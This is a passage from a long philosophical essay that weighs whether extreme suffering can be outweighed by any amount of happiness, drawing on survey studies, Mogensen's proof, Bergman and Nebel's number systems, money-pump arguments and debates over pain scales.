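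The reply also draws on personal experience. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Vinding quotes, reports that suffering seems to him to have priority even over happiness that is clearly more intense. Roger Thisdell, a meditator who has experienced many kinds of unusual bliss, denies that pleasure exists as something positive. These reports are some evidence that differences in intensity don't fully explain the asymmetry. But if they are reliable, they suggest that suffering in general has priority, which again differs from the claim that only suffering past some point does.

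Vinding's most effective point against the evolutionary argument is that we may also have biases in the other direction. Thomas Metzinger suggests that evolution gave us an "existence bias", which makes us do almost anything to stay alive. It could also make us too ready to believe that the good in life outweighs the bad. Vinding adds that we use positive and negative numbers for nearly everything, and may assign them to experiences out of habit. He also argues that intense suffering could remain useful to future beings if they have to compete, so we shouldn't assume that they will be free of it.

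These considerations weaken the evidence on both sides. Even if the evolutionary argument is right, a bias that makes pain seem ten or a thousand times more important than it is would not by itself make anyone say that *no* amount of happiness is enough. The critic needs a further explanation for that answer, such as scope insensitivity.

### What people say when psychologists ask them

The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman came closest to asking the question directly, in a pilot study published in 2001 with only 14 participants. According to Caviola and colleagues, participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people one minute each. Everyone refused to press it. When Rozin and Royzman asked what would change their minds,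 the lowest answer in the first version was 800 minutes of pleasure. In the second, all but one participant said that no number of people would be large enough.

This looks like a lexical judgement, but it is hard to read as support for LTNU. The pain lasts one minute, and hardly any defender of the threshold would say that a minute of intense pain in an otherwise good life is worse than any amount of happiness. Participants more likely objected to hurting a stranger for the pleasure of others, as in Omelas.

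Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, nearly all of them Americans recruited online, and asked about the value of whole populations rather than about actions. In the first experiment (474 people), one group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly felt something like falling in love, while the rest constantly felt something like being tortured. On average, they said 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it did not, or about three happy people for each tortured one. Another group answered the same question about the share of each person's life spent happy, and the average was 75%.

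The two groups gave very similar answers, so participants don't seem to have found trades between people harder to accept than trades within a life. Caviola and colleagues suggest that they may have treated the population as if it were one person's life. Participants who were less willing to relive their worst day in order to relive their best also tended to demand more happiness, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.11). Bergman's test relies on a link between what we would choose for ourselves and how we judge populations, and this result only modestly supports that link.

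The second experiment (356 people) used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with −1 and +1 for very mild states. The table compares the average answers with what the total view and LTNU would imply if "mild" means one point and the scale measures value.

| The happy people feel | The unhappy people feel | Average share of happy people required | Total view | LTNU |
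|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme bliss | Extreme suffering | 72% | just over 50% | 100% |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | just over 99% | 100% |
| Extreme bliss | Mild unhappiness | 62% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Mild happiness | Mild unhappiness | 65% | just over 50% | just over 50% |

Participants' answers moved in the expected direction, but not nearly far enough for any of these theories. On the total view, the required share of happy people runs from about 1% to 99%, but the answers stay between 62% and 82%. Participants seem on average to give extra weight to suffering, yet in the second row they would accept a world that is bad on the total view, with 82 mildly happy people for every 18 in the worst agony imaginable. Probably no one who had added up the happiness and suffering would give this answer.

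In the third experiment (278 people), participants had to accept that the happiness and the suffering, both mild, were equally intense. The average required share fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. Some of the asymmetry in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from participants imagining suffering as more intense than happiness. Some asymmetry remained, although 37% of participants asked for no more than 50% or 51%.

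When the researchers asked about adding one person to an existing world, the asymmetry disappeared. In one study, 157 participants judged that adding someone with a life of extreme suffering to a million people in a neutral state was about as bad as adding someone with a life of extreme bliss was good. A further study of 369 people had the same result with an empty world and with a world of ten billion. LTNU would lead us to expect the opposite, but a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better" leaves little room to express a lexical difference.

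The wording of the question also matters a great deal. One of the researchers has described a pilot that asked how many times more happy people than unhappy people a world would need. The median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 with the usual wording. In another pilot, 101 people judged whether it would be good to push a button that created one new person. They rated creating a happy person only slightly better than neutral, at 4.4 out of 7, and creating an unhappy one as extremely bad, at 1.4. So people can show little asymmetry when they judge outcomes but a very large one when they imagine acting.

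The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the paper. Stijn Bruers suspects that the question itself produced the asymmetry. Perhaps people call a world "positive" only when it clearly is, and would require an equally large majority of unhappy people to call it "negative". In that case, they could be giving happiness and suffering equal weight. The other evaluator, who is anonymous, thinks the format forced people into a utilitarian framework that they may not accept, and objects to describing an average as what "people believe" when it matches nobody's actual view. David Reinstein, who summarised the reports for The Unjournal, looked for follow-up studies and found none.

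*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the survey's asymmetry to World Happiness Report data on how people in different countries rate their lives, and finds that the total for humanity becomes negative. This result is only as reliable as the survey's ratio, which changes with the wording of the question. It also requires only a finite weight on suffering, not a lexical threshold.

### Could a survey detect a threshold?

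Someone who accepts LTNU should answer in the first experiment that 100% of the people must be happy. But someone who thinks that one tortured life is as bad as 10,000 happy lives are good should also answer 100%, because the world contains only 1,000 people. The answers therefore don't distinguish these two participants, and a larger imaginary world would have the same problem with larger weights. A person who refuses a finite offer may still give suffering a finite weight that is slightly too high for that offer.

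A survey can more easily show that people reject the threshold. Someone who says that 75% happy people are enough has judged a world with 250 people in constant torment to be better than no world at all, which contradicts LTNU. The answers about populations had an average of 75.6 and a standard deviation of 17, so at most about a third of participants can have answered 100%, as someone who agreed with LTNU would. The true share could be far smaller. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, which is sympathetic to giving suffering priority, describes the survey's finding as a weak asymmetry.

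To test for the threshold itself, researchers would have to ask whether *any* number of happy people would be enough, as Rozin and Royzman did, but about an outcome that nobody caused. Some people would probably say no. Their answers would support LTNU only if they were specific to extreme suffering, and other results suggest that people often stop responding to numbers for different reasons. Participants preferred a thousand people in perfect bliss to a billion people who were half as happy, though neither group was suffering. In a study of 789 people, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. With unhappy populations, they preferred the smaller one at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

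Respondents may really believe that extra happiness matters less and less once there is a great deal of it, an idea Knutsson suggested as another way to block offsetting. Or they may have worried about overcrowding, which several mentioned even though the instructions ruled it out. In either case, someone who says that no number of happy people could outweigh one tortured life might say the same about a much milder harm, so researchers would have to ask about both harms before attributing the answer to a threshold.

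There is also reason to doubt that unreflective answers deserve much weight here. In another study (482 people), participants compared a thousand people at −100 with the same thousand plus another thousand at −90. On average they judged the second population better, presumably because its average happiness was higher, although it contained twice as many people in near-maximal agony. Prompting people to reflect weakened this tendency somewhat overall, but the change was not statistically significant among those asked about unhappy populations.

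## Is the view coherent, and does it follow from weaker principles?

Reactions to imagined cases leave the threshold in doubt, so more general arguments would help. The view is coherent, although some utilitarians think that anyone who adds up welfare must accept that enough happiness outweighs any suffering. Mogensen validly derives LTNU from five principles, each of which many people find plausible. Whether to accept the conclusion depends largely on whether a great many slight harms can add up to a terrible one.

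### Adding welfare without ordinary numbers

Bergman points out that the instruction to add up everyone's welfare leaves open what kind of quantity we are adding. Most people picture ordinary (real) numbers, which have the Archimedean property. This means that for any two positive numbers, enough copies of the smaller one add up to more than the larger one. On the total view, this property guarantees that enough happy lives offset any tortured one. Nebel quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each. Nebel replies that well-being, unlike milk, has many dimensions, and that the assumption that we can reduce them all to one number is controversial.

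Bergman proves by counterexample that adding does not require this assumption. He describes each world by a pair of whole numbers, one for catastrophic suffering and one for ordinary welfare, and ranks the pairs lexically, like the earlier pairs for whole futures. To combine two worlds, we add the two suffering numbers and, separately, the two welfare numbers. Everyone counts equally under this rule, and extra happiness always makes a world better, but no amount of it makes up for one more catastrophe. All five utilitarian claims that Bergman keeps are true in this model, so they do not imply that happiness can offset all suffering.

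A critic could insist that "adding" means adding real numbers. Utilitarianism would then imply offsetting, but only because the critic has put the assumption into the definition, and we could still ask why welfare should add like real numbers.

As with the earlier pairs, the counterexample works only if nothing good can cancel a catastrophe. A defender of LTNU therefore has to explain why the worst suffering has no counterpart among good things, and cannot do that by choosing a particular number system.

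Bergman also considers the hyperreal numbers, which include all the real numbers and some that are larger than every real number. They obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Let ω be one of these larger numbers, and let a tortured life count for −ω. A future with one tortured life and a trillion happy ones at +50 each then has a value of −ω plus 50 trillion. This is below zero because ω is larger than any real number, and it would stay below zero with a trillion times as many happy people.

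Happiness still counts in this system, because −ω + 51 is greater than −ω + 50. A second victim also makes things worse, because −2ω is less than −ω. Using ∞ instead would not work, because ∞ + 50 and ∞ + ∞ both equal ∞, so a billion victims would be no worse than one. Nebel mentions that risk raises a similar problem, because if something has infinite value, so does any chance of it, and we have no reason to prefer a large chance to a small one. With hyperreals, a one-in-two risk of torture counts for −ω/2 and a one-in-ten risk for −ω/10, so the smaller risk is better.

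For a defender of the threshold, hyperreals still have two drawbacks that pairs of numbers avoid. They make torture infinitely many times as bad as an ordinary pain. Ord accused defenders of the threshold of believing this, and Knutsson denied that they had to. Hyperreals also block offsetting only for finite numbers of happy lives, since an infinite number, counted in the same system, could add up to more than ω.

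### Gambles and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences between gambles, which critics have used against the threshold. It has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
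- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, when the two gambles are otherwise identical.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when it is large enough.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if each outcome had a real-number score and she wanted the highest average score. The critics conclude that torture must have some finite score, which enough happiness could outweigh. Bergman admits that he first answered this badly, by claiming that the theorem provides only a ranking and no magnitudes. He now replies that the theorem applies only to people who accept continuity, which he rejects. Let A be a magnificent future, B a modest one without torture, and C one that contains torture. Continuity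 implies that a gamble between A and C is better than a guarantee of B if the chance of C is small enough. Bergman thinks that no chance of C is small enough.

However, he concedes too much when he agrees that the theorem implies offsetting wherever it applies. The theorem assigns scores to whole outcomes, and nothing in the four conditions implies that two happy lives score twice as much as one. Suppose that each tortured life takes three points off an outcome's score, and that everything else, which sums to H, contributes H/(1 + |H|) points, where |H| is the absolute value of H. This contribution always lies between −1 and +1, so it can never rise by enough to make up for three points. When there is no risk, these scores rank outcomes exactly as the pairs do, and ordinary joys can offset ordinary pains without limit. Every outcome still has a real-number score, and someone who maximises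 her expected score satisfies all four conditions, including continuity.

This scoring rule has a drawback when there is risk. If H is 0, raising it to 9 adds 0.9 points, which justifies any risk below 30% of one tortured life. If H is already a million, raising it by 9 justifies a risk of only about three in a trillion. So the risk of torture we should accept to make some people happy would depend on how many other happy people there are, even if nothing we do affects them.

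A believer in the threshold can accept this dependence and keep continuity, but Bergman doesn't. He holds that a one-in-ten-billion chance of lifelong torture, together with one certain blissful life, is good if and only if ten billion blissful lives could justify one life of torture. Since he thinks they couldn't, he rejects the gamble too.

### Can a trader exploit someone who believes in the threshold?

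A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone where she started but poorer, even though she is glad to make each trade. Suppose she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If she has an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get her apple back. Philosophers often treat this as a sign that her preferences are irrational.

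Bergman claims that nobody can do this to a person who refuses every gamble involving torture. He is right in the most natural version of the case. Suppose she compares gambles by the expected number of tortured lives and, if those are equal, by the expected sum of everything else. She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never form a cycle. Every trade she accepts gives her a gamble that she ranks higher, so she can't end up with her first gamble minus a few pennies. The trader can't exploit chance events along the way either, because her preferences satisfy independence. Once she has learned how some of the uncertainty turned out, she still wants to follow the plan that she preferred at the start.

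In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends all four of the theorem's conditions as requirements of rationality. He finds compelling money pumps against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to a money pump against those who violate continuity. Suppose our believer holds a gamble that will almost certainly turn out well but carries a tiny chance of torture. A trader offers to remove that chance for a thousand pounds, and she pays. She would pay the same amount even if the chance were one in a billion billion, so the trader can collect a fixed sum for removing an arbitrarily small risk.

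Gustafsson allows that this may not be as clear a sign of irrationality as a guaranteed loss. He also thinks the argument is compelling only if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in her preferences. But our believer claims to have such a difference, one that no finite amount of money can bridge, so she will say that what she got was worth the money. The argument therefore doesn't refute Bergman's claim, though the claim commits her to paying any ordinary price for even the smallest reduction in the risk of torture.

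### The proof

A reader of Bergman's essay thought that his assumptions contradicted each other in another way. The reader's argument uses gambles, but it also works without them. Suppose that enough moderate suffering is worse than a little extreme suffering, and that enough happiness can offset any amount of moderate suffering. Then the happiness that offsets the moderate suffering also offsets the extreme suffering, which is less bad. Bergman replies that no amount of moderate suffering is worse than extreme suffering. So anyone who accepts the threshold for happiness, and thinks that enough happiness can always offset moderate suffering, must also accept a threshold between moderate and extreme suffering. Mogensen argues in the opposite direction, from a threshold among bad lives to a threshold for happiness.

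The argument appeared in the 2022 working paper and later in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Three of its principles are about ranking populations in general. Completeness and transitivity are the conditions already described, applied to populations instead of gambles. Separability is the principle that adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better. The other two principles are about bad lives:

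- **The agony premise.** There is some number of tortured lives, m, that is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
- **The outweighing premise.** Whatever good lives we add to the world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough bad lives, even if each of these is only barely bad.

Mogensen calls the agony premise CON-RRC, because it is the contrary of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's version, this conclusion is that some vast population whose lives are almost worth living would be worse than one of ten billion people who live long lives of "unalloyed excruciating agony". Many people find that very hard to believe.

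The proof begins by getting from m tortured lives down to one. Let m be ten billion, and suppose that a single tortured life is *not* worse than every number of barely bad lives. By completeness, it is then at least as good as some number of them, say a million:

[tortured] ≽ 1,000,000 [barely bad]

Suppose one tortured life is at least as good as a million barely bad ones. By separability, we can add a tortured life to both sides, so two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life plus a million barely bad ones. We can also add a million barely bad lives to both sides of the original comparison, so one tortured life plus a million barely bad ones is at least as good as two million barely bad ones. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million barely bad ones.

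We can continue this way to three tortured lives and three million barely bad ones, and eventually to ten billion tortured lives and ten quadrillion barely bad ones. That contradicts the agony premise, as would any other number in place of a million. So one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

Now take any existing population X and any group Y of good lives, such as trillions of people in bliss. By the outweighing premise, there is some number n of barely bad lives that makes the whole addition a change for the worse:

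X ≻ X + Y + n[barely bad]

This n may be astronomically large, but one tortured life is worse than n barely bad lives. By separability, it is still worse when X and Y are present:

X + Y + n[barely bad] ≻ X + Y + [tortured]

Transitivity then gives X ≻ X + Y + [tortured], which is LTNU. If we add more bliss, n has to grow, but the one tortured life is worse than n barely bad lives for every n, so in the proof a single level of badness outweighs every set of good lives.

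### Barely bad lives in both premises

Barely bad lives connect the two halves of the proof. Under the agony premise, no number of barely bad lives is as bad as m tortured lives. Under the outweighing premise, enough of them can outweigh any amount of bliss. These premises are consistent, but together they already contain much of the asymmetry between happiness and suffering.

Mogensen expects many people to accept the outweighing premise because they doubt that any lives are valuable enough to justify accepting unlimited numbers of bad lives. He concedes that they might be less confident if the bad lives were only just not worth living. But the proof uses only bad lives of that kind, so the premise has the least support in the cases the argument relies on.

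The outweighing premise also makes it hard to avoid Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of ten billion or more excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. Suppose instead that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. Presumably, any number of barely bad lives can be offset by enough barely good ones. The ten billion excellent lives are better than those barely good lives, so they can also offset any number of barely bad ones, which contradicts the outweighing premise.

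Someone who accepts all of Mogensen's principles must therefore accept Parfit's conclusion or deny that slightly good lives can make up for slightly bad ones. This makes the proof less persuasive, because the people most attracted to the agony premise are likely to find both repugnant conclusions unacceptable.

### Giving up transitivity, separability or completeness

Though Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have questioned transitivity, Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of rejecting it. Separability is more open to doubt, but giving it up has strange results. If we rank populations by average welfare, adding someone with welfare +10 improves the world when the average is 9 and makes it worse when the average is 11. Whether it would be good to have a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision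 whether to have children." Nebel makes a similar objection to the idea that each additional life is worth less than the one before, since a new life's value would then depend on how many people live on distant planets.

Completeness is the most tempting of the three to reject. In Nebel's example, the Beatles album *Revolver* seems neither better nor worse than *Rubber Soul*, but they don't seem equally good either, since adding one great song to *Revolver* need not make it the better album. Perhaps some populations are similarly incomparable. If so, we can no longer show that one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones, because a tortured life that is not worse than them need not be at least as good.

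However, the second half of the proof still works with m tortured lives:

X ≻ X + Y + m[tortured]

Mogensen also defines this weaker version of LTNU. If m is ten billion, a future with only a few victims may not fall under the veto. But Mogensen doesn't think this helps much, and cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people. Ten billion is one in a billion billion of that, so torture could be extremely rare and still have more than ten billion victims.

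Giving up completeness does not fully rescue even a future with one tortured life. The repeated additions still show that one tortured life can't be at least as good as any number of barely bad ones. Together with the outweighing premise, this implies that adding one tortured life and any number of good lives is either worse than adding nobody or incomparable with it.

Mogensen adds that incomplete preferences have well-known problems of their own, and Gustafsson's money pumps are among them. If Gustafsson is right, a critic who gives up completeness to avoid LTNU can be exploited in a way that Bergman's believer cannot. Even Nebel, whose theory requires incomparable populations, says in a note that he now has serious doubts about whether there can be any.

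### Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest way to reject the agony premise is to hold the total view. If a tortured life counts for −1,000,000 and a barely bad one for −1, ten billion tortured lives are exactly as bad as ten quadrillion barely bad ones. One more barely bad life makes the second population worse, so the total view implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this conclusion is. Mogensen reports that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson cannot see why it is repugnant. He offers no new direct argument about it, but he regards his proof as a reason to accept it and to be more forgiving of the total view. If the alternative is that one tortured life outweighs trillions of blissful ones, perhaps we should add up welfare across lives, as the total view does.

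The reverse conclusion is easier to accept if barely bad lives are dreadful. But defenders of the total view often respond to Parfit by setting the zero level high, suggesting that even the lives of affluent Westerners may be barely worth living. A crowded world of such lives doesn't sound repugnant. Nebel, following Mulgan, observes that a high zero level makes the reverse conclusion much worse. A barely bad life would then be only slightly worse than an affluent Westerner's, yet enough such lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured from birth to death. If we set the zero level low enough to make this acceptable, Parfit's conclusion is again about a vast population of grim lives, and so is harder to accept.

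A more cautious critic might reject the agony premise without accepting the reverse conclusion, by holding that ten billion tortured lives and some vast number of barely bad lives are incomparable. She would have to give up completeness. If she kept it, rejecting the agony premise would commit her to saying that the tortured lives are at least as good as some number of barely bad ones. Since each extra bad life makes things worse, the tortured lives would then be better than any larger number of barely bad ones, and the reverse conclusion would be true.

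Even this does not let her avoid a conclusion she probably wants to reject. If the outweighing premise is true, adding enough tortured lives is never at least as good as adding nobody, however many blissful lives are added with them.

### Denying the outweighing premise

Anyone who rejects the outweighing premise must think that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism, which puts what is important in a life before what is trivial, implies this. If an excellent life is (1, 0) and a barely bad life is (0, −1), one excellent life and a trillion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0).

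This would affect how we judge the present world. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any time. Many wild animals also produce vast numbers of offspring that die almost at once. A cod, for example, may leave a million fry. These short lives may well not be worth living, but many may be only barely bad, because the animals die so young and are perhaps hardly conscious. If the outweighing premise is true, their numbers could easily make the world bad on balance. If it is false, the best human lives could make the world good however many such animals there are. A reader who finds that too convenient for humans has a reason to keep the premise.

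Nebel objects to lexical total utilitarianism because it implies that a single excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones, and that a single horrible life is worse than any number of nearly worthwhile ones. He wants to make these claims only about large enough groups of excellent or horrible lives. His theory therefore has a threshold for each dimension, Δ for the important one and δ for the trivial one. A population that is ahead by more than Δ on the important dimension is better, whatever the difference on the trivial one. If its lead is Δ or less and it is behind on the trivial dimension, it is better only when the ratio of its lead to its deficit is greater than Δ/δ. Otherwise the two populations are incomparable.

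Suppose Δ is 10, δ is 1,000, and a tortured life is (−1, 0). One tortured life is worse than 99 barely bad lives, because the lead of 1 divided by the deficit of 99 is just over 1/100. It is incomparable with 100 or more. Eleven tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, because the lead is greater than Δ. So the agony premise is true, with m equal to eleven. But eleven excellent lives outweigh any number of barely bad ones, so the outweighing premise is false. Two excellent lives also outweigh one tortured life.

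Nebel deliberately leaves open what belongs on the important dimension, though he suggests things like virtue, knowledge and friendship. His theory answers LTNU only if the badness of agony is on the same dimension as these goods, so that enough friendship and knowledge can cancel it. Someone who believes in the threshold will deny this, and we can't use the mathematics to decide who is right. Nebel also notes that a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, can't use the theory unless she gives some pleasures or pains lexical priority over others.

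LTNU could be true even if the outweighing premise is false. Bergman suggests that a "divine bliss" might be better than any amount of ordinary happiness yet still unable to make up for extreme suffering. We could then compare populations first by tortured lives, then by divine bliss, and then by everything else. No number of barely bad lives would outweigh the bliss, but a single tortured life would. This version of LTNU suits someone who rejects both repugnant conclusions, but she can't use Mogensen's proof to support it.

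| Theory | Agony premise | Outweighing premise | Can good lives offset one tortured life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | False | True | Yes |
| Pairs, with only torture in first place | True | True | No |
| Lexical total utilitarianism, and Nebel's theory | True | False | Yes, if they are excellent |
| Three numbers: torture, then bliss, then the rest | True | False | No |

### Which implications are disturbing?

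Because the proof is valid, anyone who rejects LTNU must reject at least one of the proof's principles. The dispute is over which implications are hardest to accept. In his comments for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding complains that Mogensen repeatedly mentions the "disturbing implications" of LTNU but specifies only one, that extinction would be desirable. Mogensen never calls the implications of rejecting LTNU disturbing, though Vinding thinks they may be more so.

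Vinding also denies that LTNU strictly implies the conclusion about extinction. LTNU compares tortured lives only with good lives, so someone can accept it and still believe that other evils, such as killings and rights violations, are about as bad as a tortured life. He finds the name unfortunate because, for the same reason, the principle does not imply any kind of utilitarianism.

The complaint about wording is partly fair. Mogensen acknowledges that many people find the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion hard to believe. But he treats what LTNU appears to imply about extinction as a reason to reconsider that conclusion, and gives much less attention to the opposite response. A reader who is more troubled by the idea that billions of lifelong tortures could be better than a large number of slightly bad lives can take the same proof as a reason to accept LTNU.

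Vinding's point about other evils helps less in the case of the trillions of happy people and the one in agony, because neither that future nor one in which nobody ever lives involves killings or violated rights. LTNU implies that the empty world is better, and a defender of the view has to find this easier to believe than the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, or than the claim that the best lives outweigh any number of barely bad ones.

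## Where would the threshold lie, and must it be sharp?

If the premises of Mogensen's proof are true, some level of suffering is bad enough to outweigh every set of good lives, but the proof does not identify that level. A defender of the threshold has to say what kind of suffering crosses it, and why suffering just above it matters so much more than suffering just below it when the severity of pain seems to vary continuously.

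### What might count as extreme

The simplest proposal is that pain becomes extreme at a certain intensity, however long it lasts. An otherwise perfect world would then be worse than an empty one if a single person in it spent one second above that intensity. The same would be true of a microsecond. Bergman began his 2025 essay intending to accept this, but he lost confidence as he wrote. He points out that a nanosecond with your hand on a hot frying pan may not feel like a nanosecond from the middle of an hour there, so the two may differ in intensity. But he also suspects that very short experiences matter less even when they are just as intense. If so, intensity alone can't set the threshold.

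The obvious fix is to require a minimum duration as well, which is how Vinding reads Mayerfeld. If the line is an hour of torture, enough happiness can offset 3,599 seconds but not 3,600. We must also decide whether the seconds have to be consecutive and belong to the same person. If they must be consecutive, a torturer who pauses briefly every 59 minutes never crosses the line. If seconds add up across people, torturing 3,600 people for one second each would cross it, though none of them has gone through anything like an hour of torture.

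Mogensen's own threshold, the welfare of a whole life, avoids these puzzles, because a short pain rarely makes an entire life terrible. But how much an agony matters then depends on the rest of the life. The woman who has sixty good years after a month of torture doesn't cross the threshold, but she might have if she had died at the end of that month. Anyone who thinks nothing can make up for torture will object. Short lives cause the opposite problem. A newborn who lives for ten minutes in agony has nothing good in her life, yet a life so brief may be only barely bad, as Mogensen suggests of young animals that die soon after birth.

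Mogensen also notes that we could set the threshold so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever live a life that bad. LTNU would then be much easier to accept, but it would have little bearing on the suffering that made people believe in a threshold.

Tomasik and Vinding favour a different test, on which suffering is extreme when the sufferer cannot consent to it. We can take this to mean that no later reward would make her agree, at that moment, to go on. The Center for Reducing Suffering likes this test's flexibility. It sets no fixed temperature or duration, so it allows for a pain of constant intensity that is bearable for a while and then becomes unbearable.

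However, whether someone refuses depends on more than how bad she feels. A terrified child in a dentist's chair might turn down every reward, while a prisoner protecting her friends might endure something far worse. Infants and most animals can't consider an offer. An animal may always flee from pain because it can't think about the distant future, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it would reject any reward.

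The answer also depends on when we ask. Bergman quotes a man with cluster headaches, attacks of severe pain around one eye, who has thought during them of jumping off the top floor of his building. But he knows that the attacks will end and that he won't have another for three to five years. He might refuse any reward for continuing at the worst moment, yet may well think between attacks that his life is worth the pain. The consent test counts only the first judgement, on the grounds that he knows best how bad the pain is when he is in it. But like the injured extreme-sports enthusiast, he is a poor judge during an attack of what he would be giving up.

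Whichever test we choose, we have to decide how high to set the threshold. One of Bergman's commenters saw a dilemma. If only the worst torture counts, the view implies that we should accept vast amounts of slightly less severe suffering to prevent a little of the worst torture. If a broken hip counts, the view becomes hard to distinguish in practice from negative utilitarianism without a threshold, since some people in any large population will break a hip.

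### What pain ratings can settle

Cluster headaches are among the worst pains that people regularly survive and describe. A 2021 paper by Mark Burish and colleagues reports a survey of 1,604 people who have them. Respondents rated their attacks at 9.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The next worst pain was childbirth, at 7.2. Respondents were remembering their pain rather than rating it as they felt it, and people with the worst attacks may have been more likely to answer. Still, the gap is large. With ratings this close to 10, the scale can't distinguish a very bad attack from one that is much worse.

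In 1999, Paul Myles and colleagues studied how pain ratings relate to the intensity of pain. They asked 52 patients recovering from surgery to mark their pain on a line, then mark where pain twice as bad would go. The second mark was on average 2.12 times as far along. For pain half as bad, it was 0.45 times as far. This suggests that such scales are roughly linear, but the study covered only mild to moderate pain. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson argued in 2019 that the scales are closer to logarithmic, so that each point near the top stands for a much bigger increase in pain than a point near the bottom.

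This disagreement matters a great deal for how we rank problems. If pain scales are linear, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 1. If each point multiplies the intensity by ten, a 10 is a billion times as intense as a 1. But no pain scale, however steep, can show that there is a threshold, because a billion is still finite and enough happiness could outweigh suffering a billion times as bad as a mild ache.

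Pain ratings also don't show how to add pains together. Vinding (2022) points out in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* that a pain rated 100 does not consist of a hundred mild pains, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a hundred mild pains are as bad as one severe one. It is also unclear whether one patient's 9 is the same as another's. We can use ratings to identify experiences that may count as extreme suffering, but we need a further claim about value to conclude that happiness can't offset those experiences.

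### Cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree

The best-known objection to thresholds doesn't depend on any particular scale. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses it to defend the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's notorious claim that we should prefer one person being tortured for fifty years to an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye.

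A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse than one person boiling in water at 200 degrees, since each would suffer almost exactly as much as that one person. Ten thousand people in water at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. If we continue down to 110 degrees, which is uncomfortably hot if the scale is Fahrenheit, we reach 10^18,000 people after 9,000 steps, a one followed by 18,000 zeros. If every step makes things worse, and betterness is transitive, then having all these people in uncomfortable baths is worse than having one person boil.

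Bentham's Bulldog calls the principle behind each step Replacement. On this principle, making suffering very slightly less intense while inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse. The sequence compares suffering only with suffering, but it threatens LTNU in the way Bergman's reader described. If enough happiness can offset any number of uncomfortable baths, it can also offset the one boiling, which is less bad than a large enough number of those baths.

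One objection is that the sequence varies the temperature of the water rather than directly varying how bad the experience is. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses a version in which one person burns at 500 degrees for a day, then at 490 degrees for ten days, and so on, until she spends 10^45 days at 50 degrees. Anyone exposed to 50-degree heat for that long would eventually feel much worse than uncomfortably hot. We can therefore agree that the last stage is worse than the first without agreeing that mild discomfort adds up to agony. This is a good reply to that version, but not to the one with the baths, which adds people instead of days, so that nobody in the last bath feels worse than uncomfortable.

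A reader of Bentham's Bulldog gave a different reply, based on the nervous system. Specks of dust activate touch fibres whose signals the brain mostly filters out, whereas torture activates pain fibres and the circuits behind agony. No number of touch signals produces agony, just as a trillion raindrops at 20 degrees don't add up to the heat of a bolt of plasma. This may be right about how pain works in a single body. But the conclusion of the sequence is that 10^18,000 mild discomforts are worse in total, not that they would feel like agony to anyone, and the biology doesn't settle whether they are worse. The boundary between touch and pain is also in the wrong place for LTNU, since a mild headache is on the same side of it as torture.

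Someone who rejects Replacement for intensity may still accept it for duration, and Bentham's Bulldog uses this to make Replacement for intensity harder to reject. Replace a ten-minute pain with 100,000 equally intense pains that are each a second shorter, which seems worse. Doing this 599 times in all leaves 10^2,995 one-second pains. Now replace each of those with a ten-minute pain of slightly lower intensity, which seems much worse. By transitivity, some number of the less intense pains is worse than the original pain. To avoid this conclusion, a believer in a threshold has to deny either that a pain is worse if it is imperceptibly less intense but lasts hundreds of times as long, or that it is worse for 100,000 times as many people to suffer a pain that is one second shorter.

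### A principle against a case

Replacement and transitivity both seem true, and so does the claim that no number of specks is as bad as torture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should trust the two principles. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so it is not surprising that Replacement has an unattractive implication.

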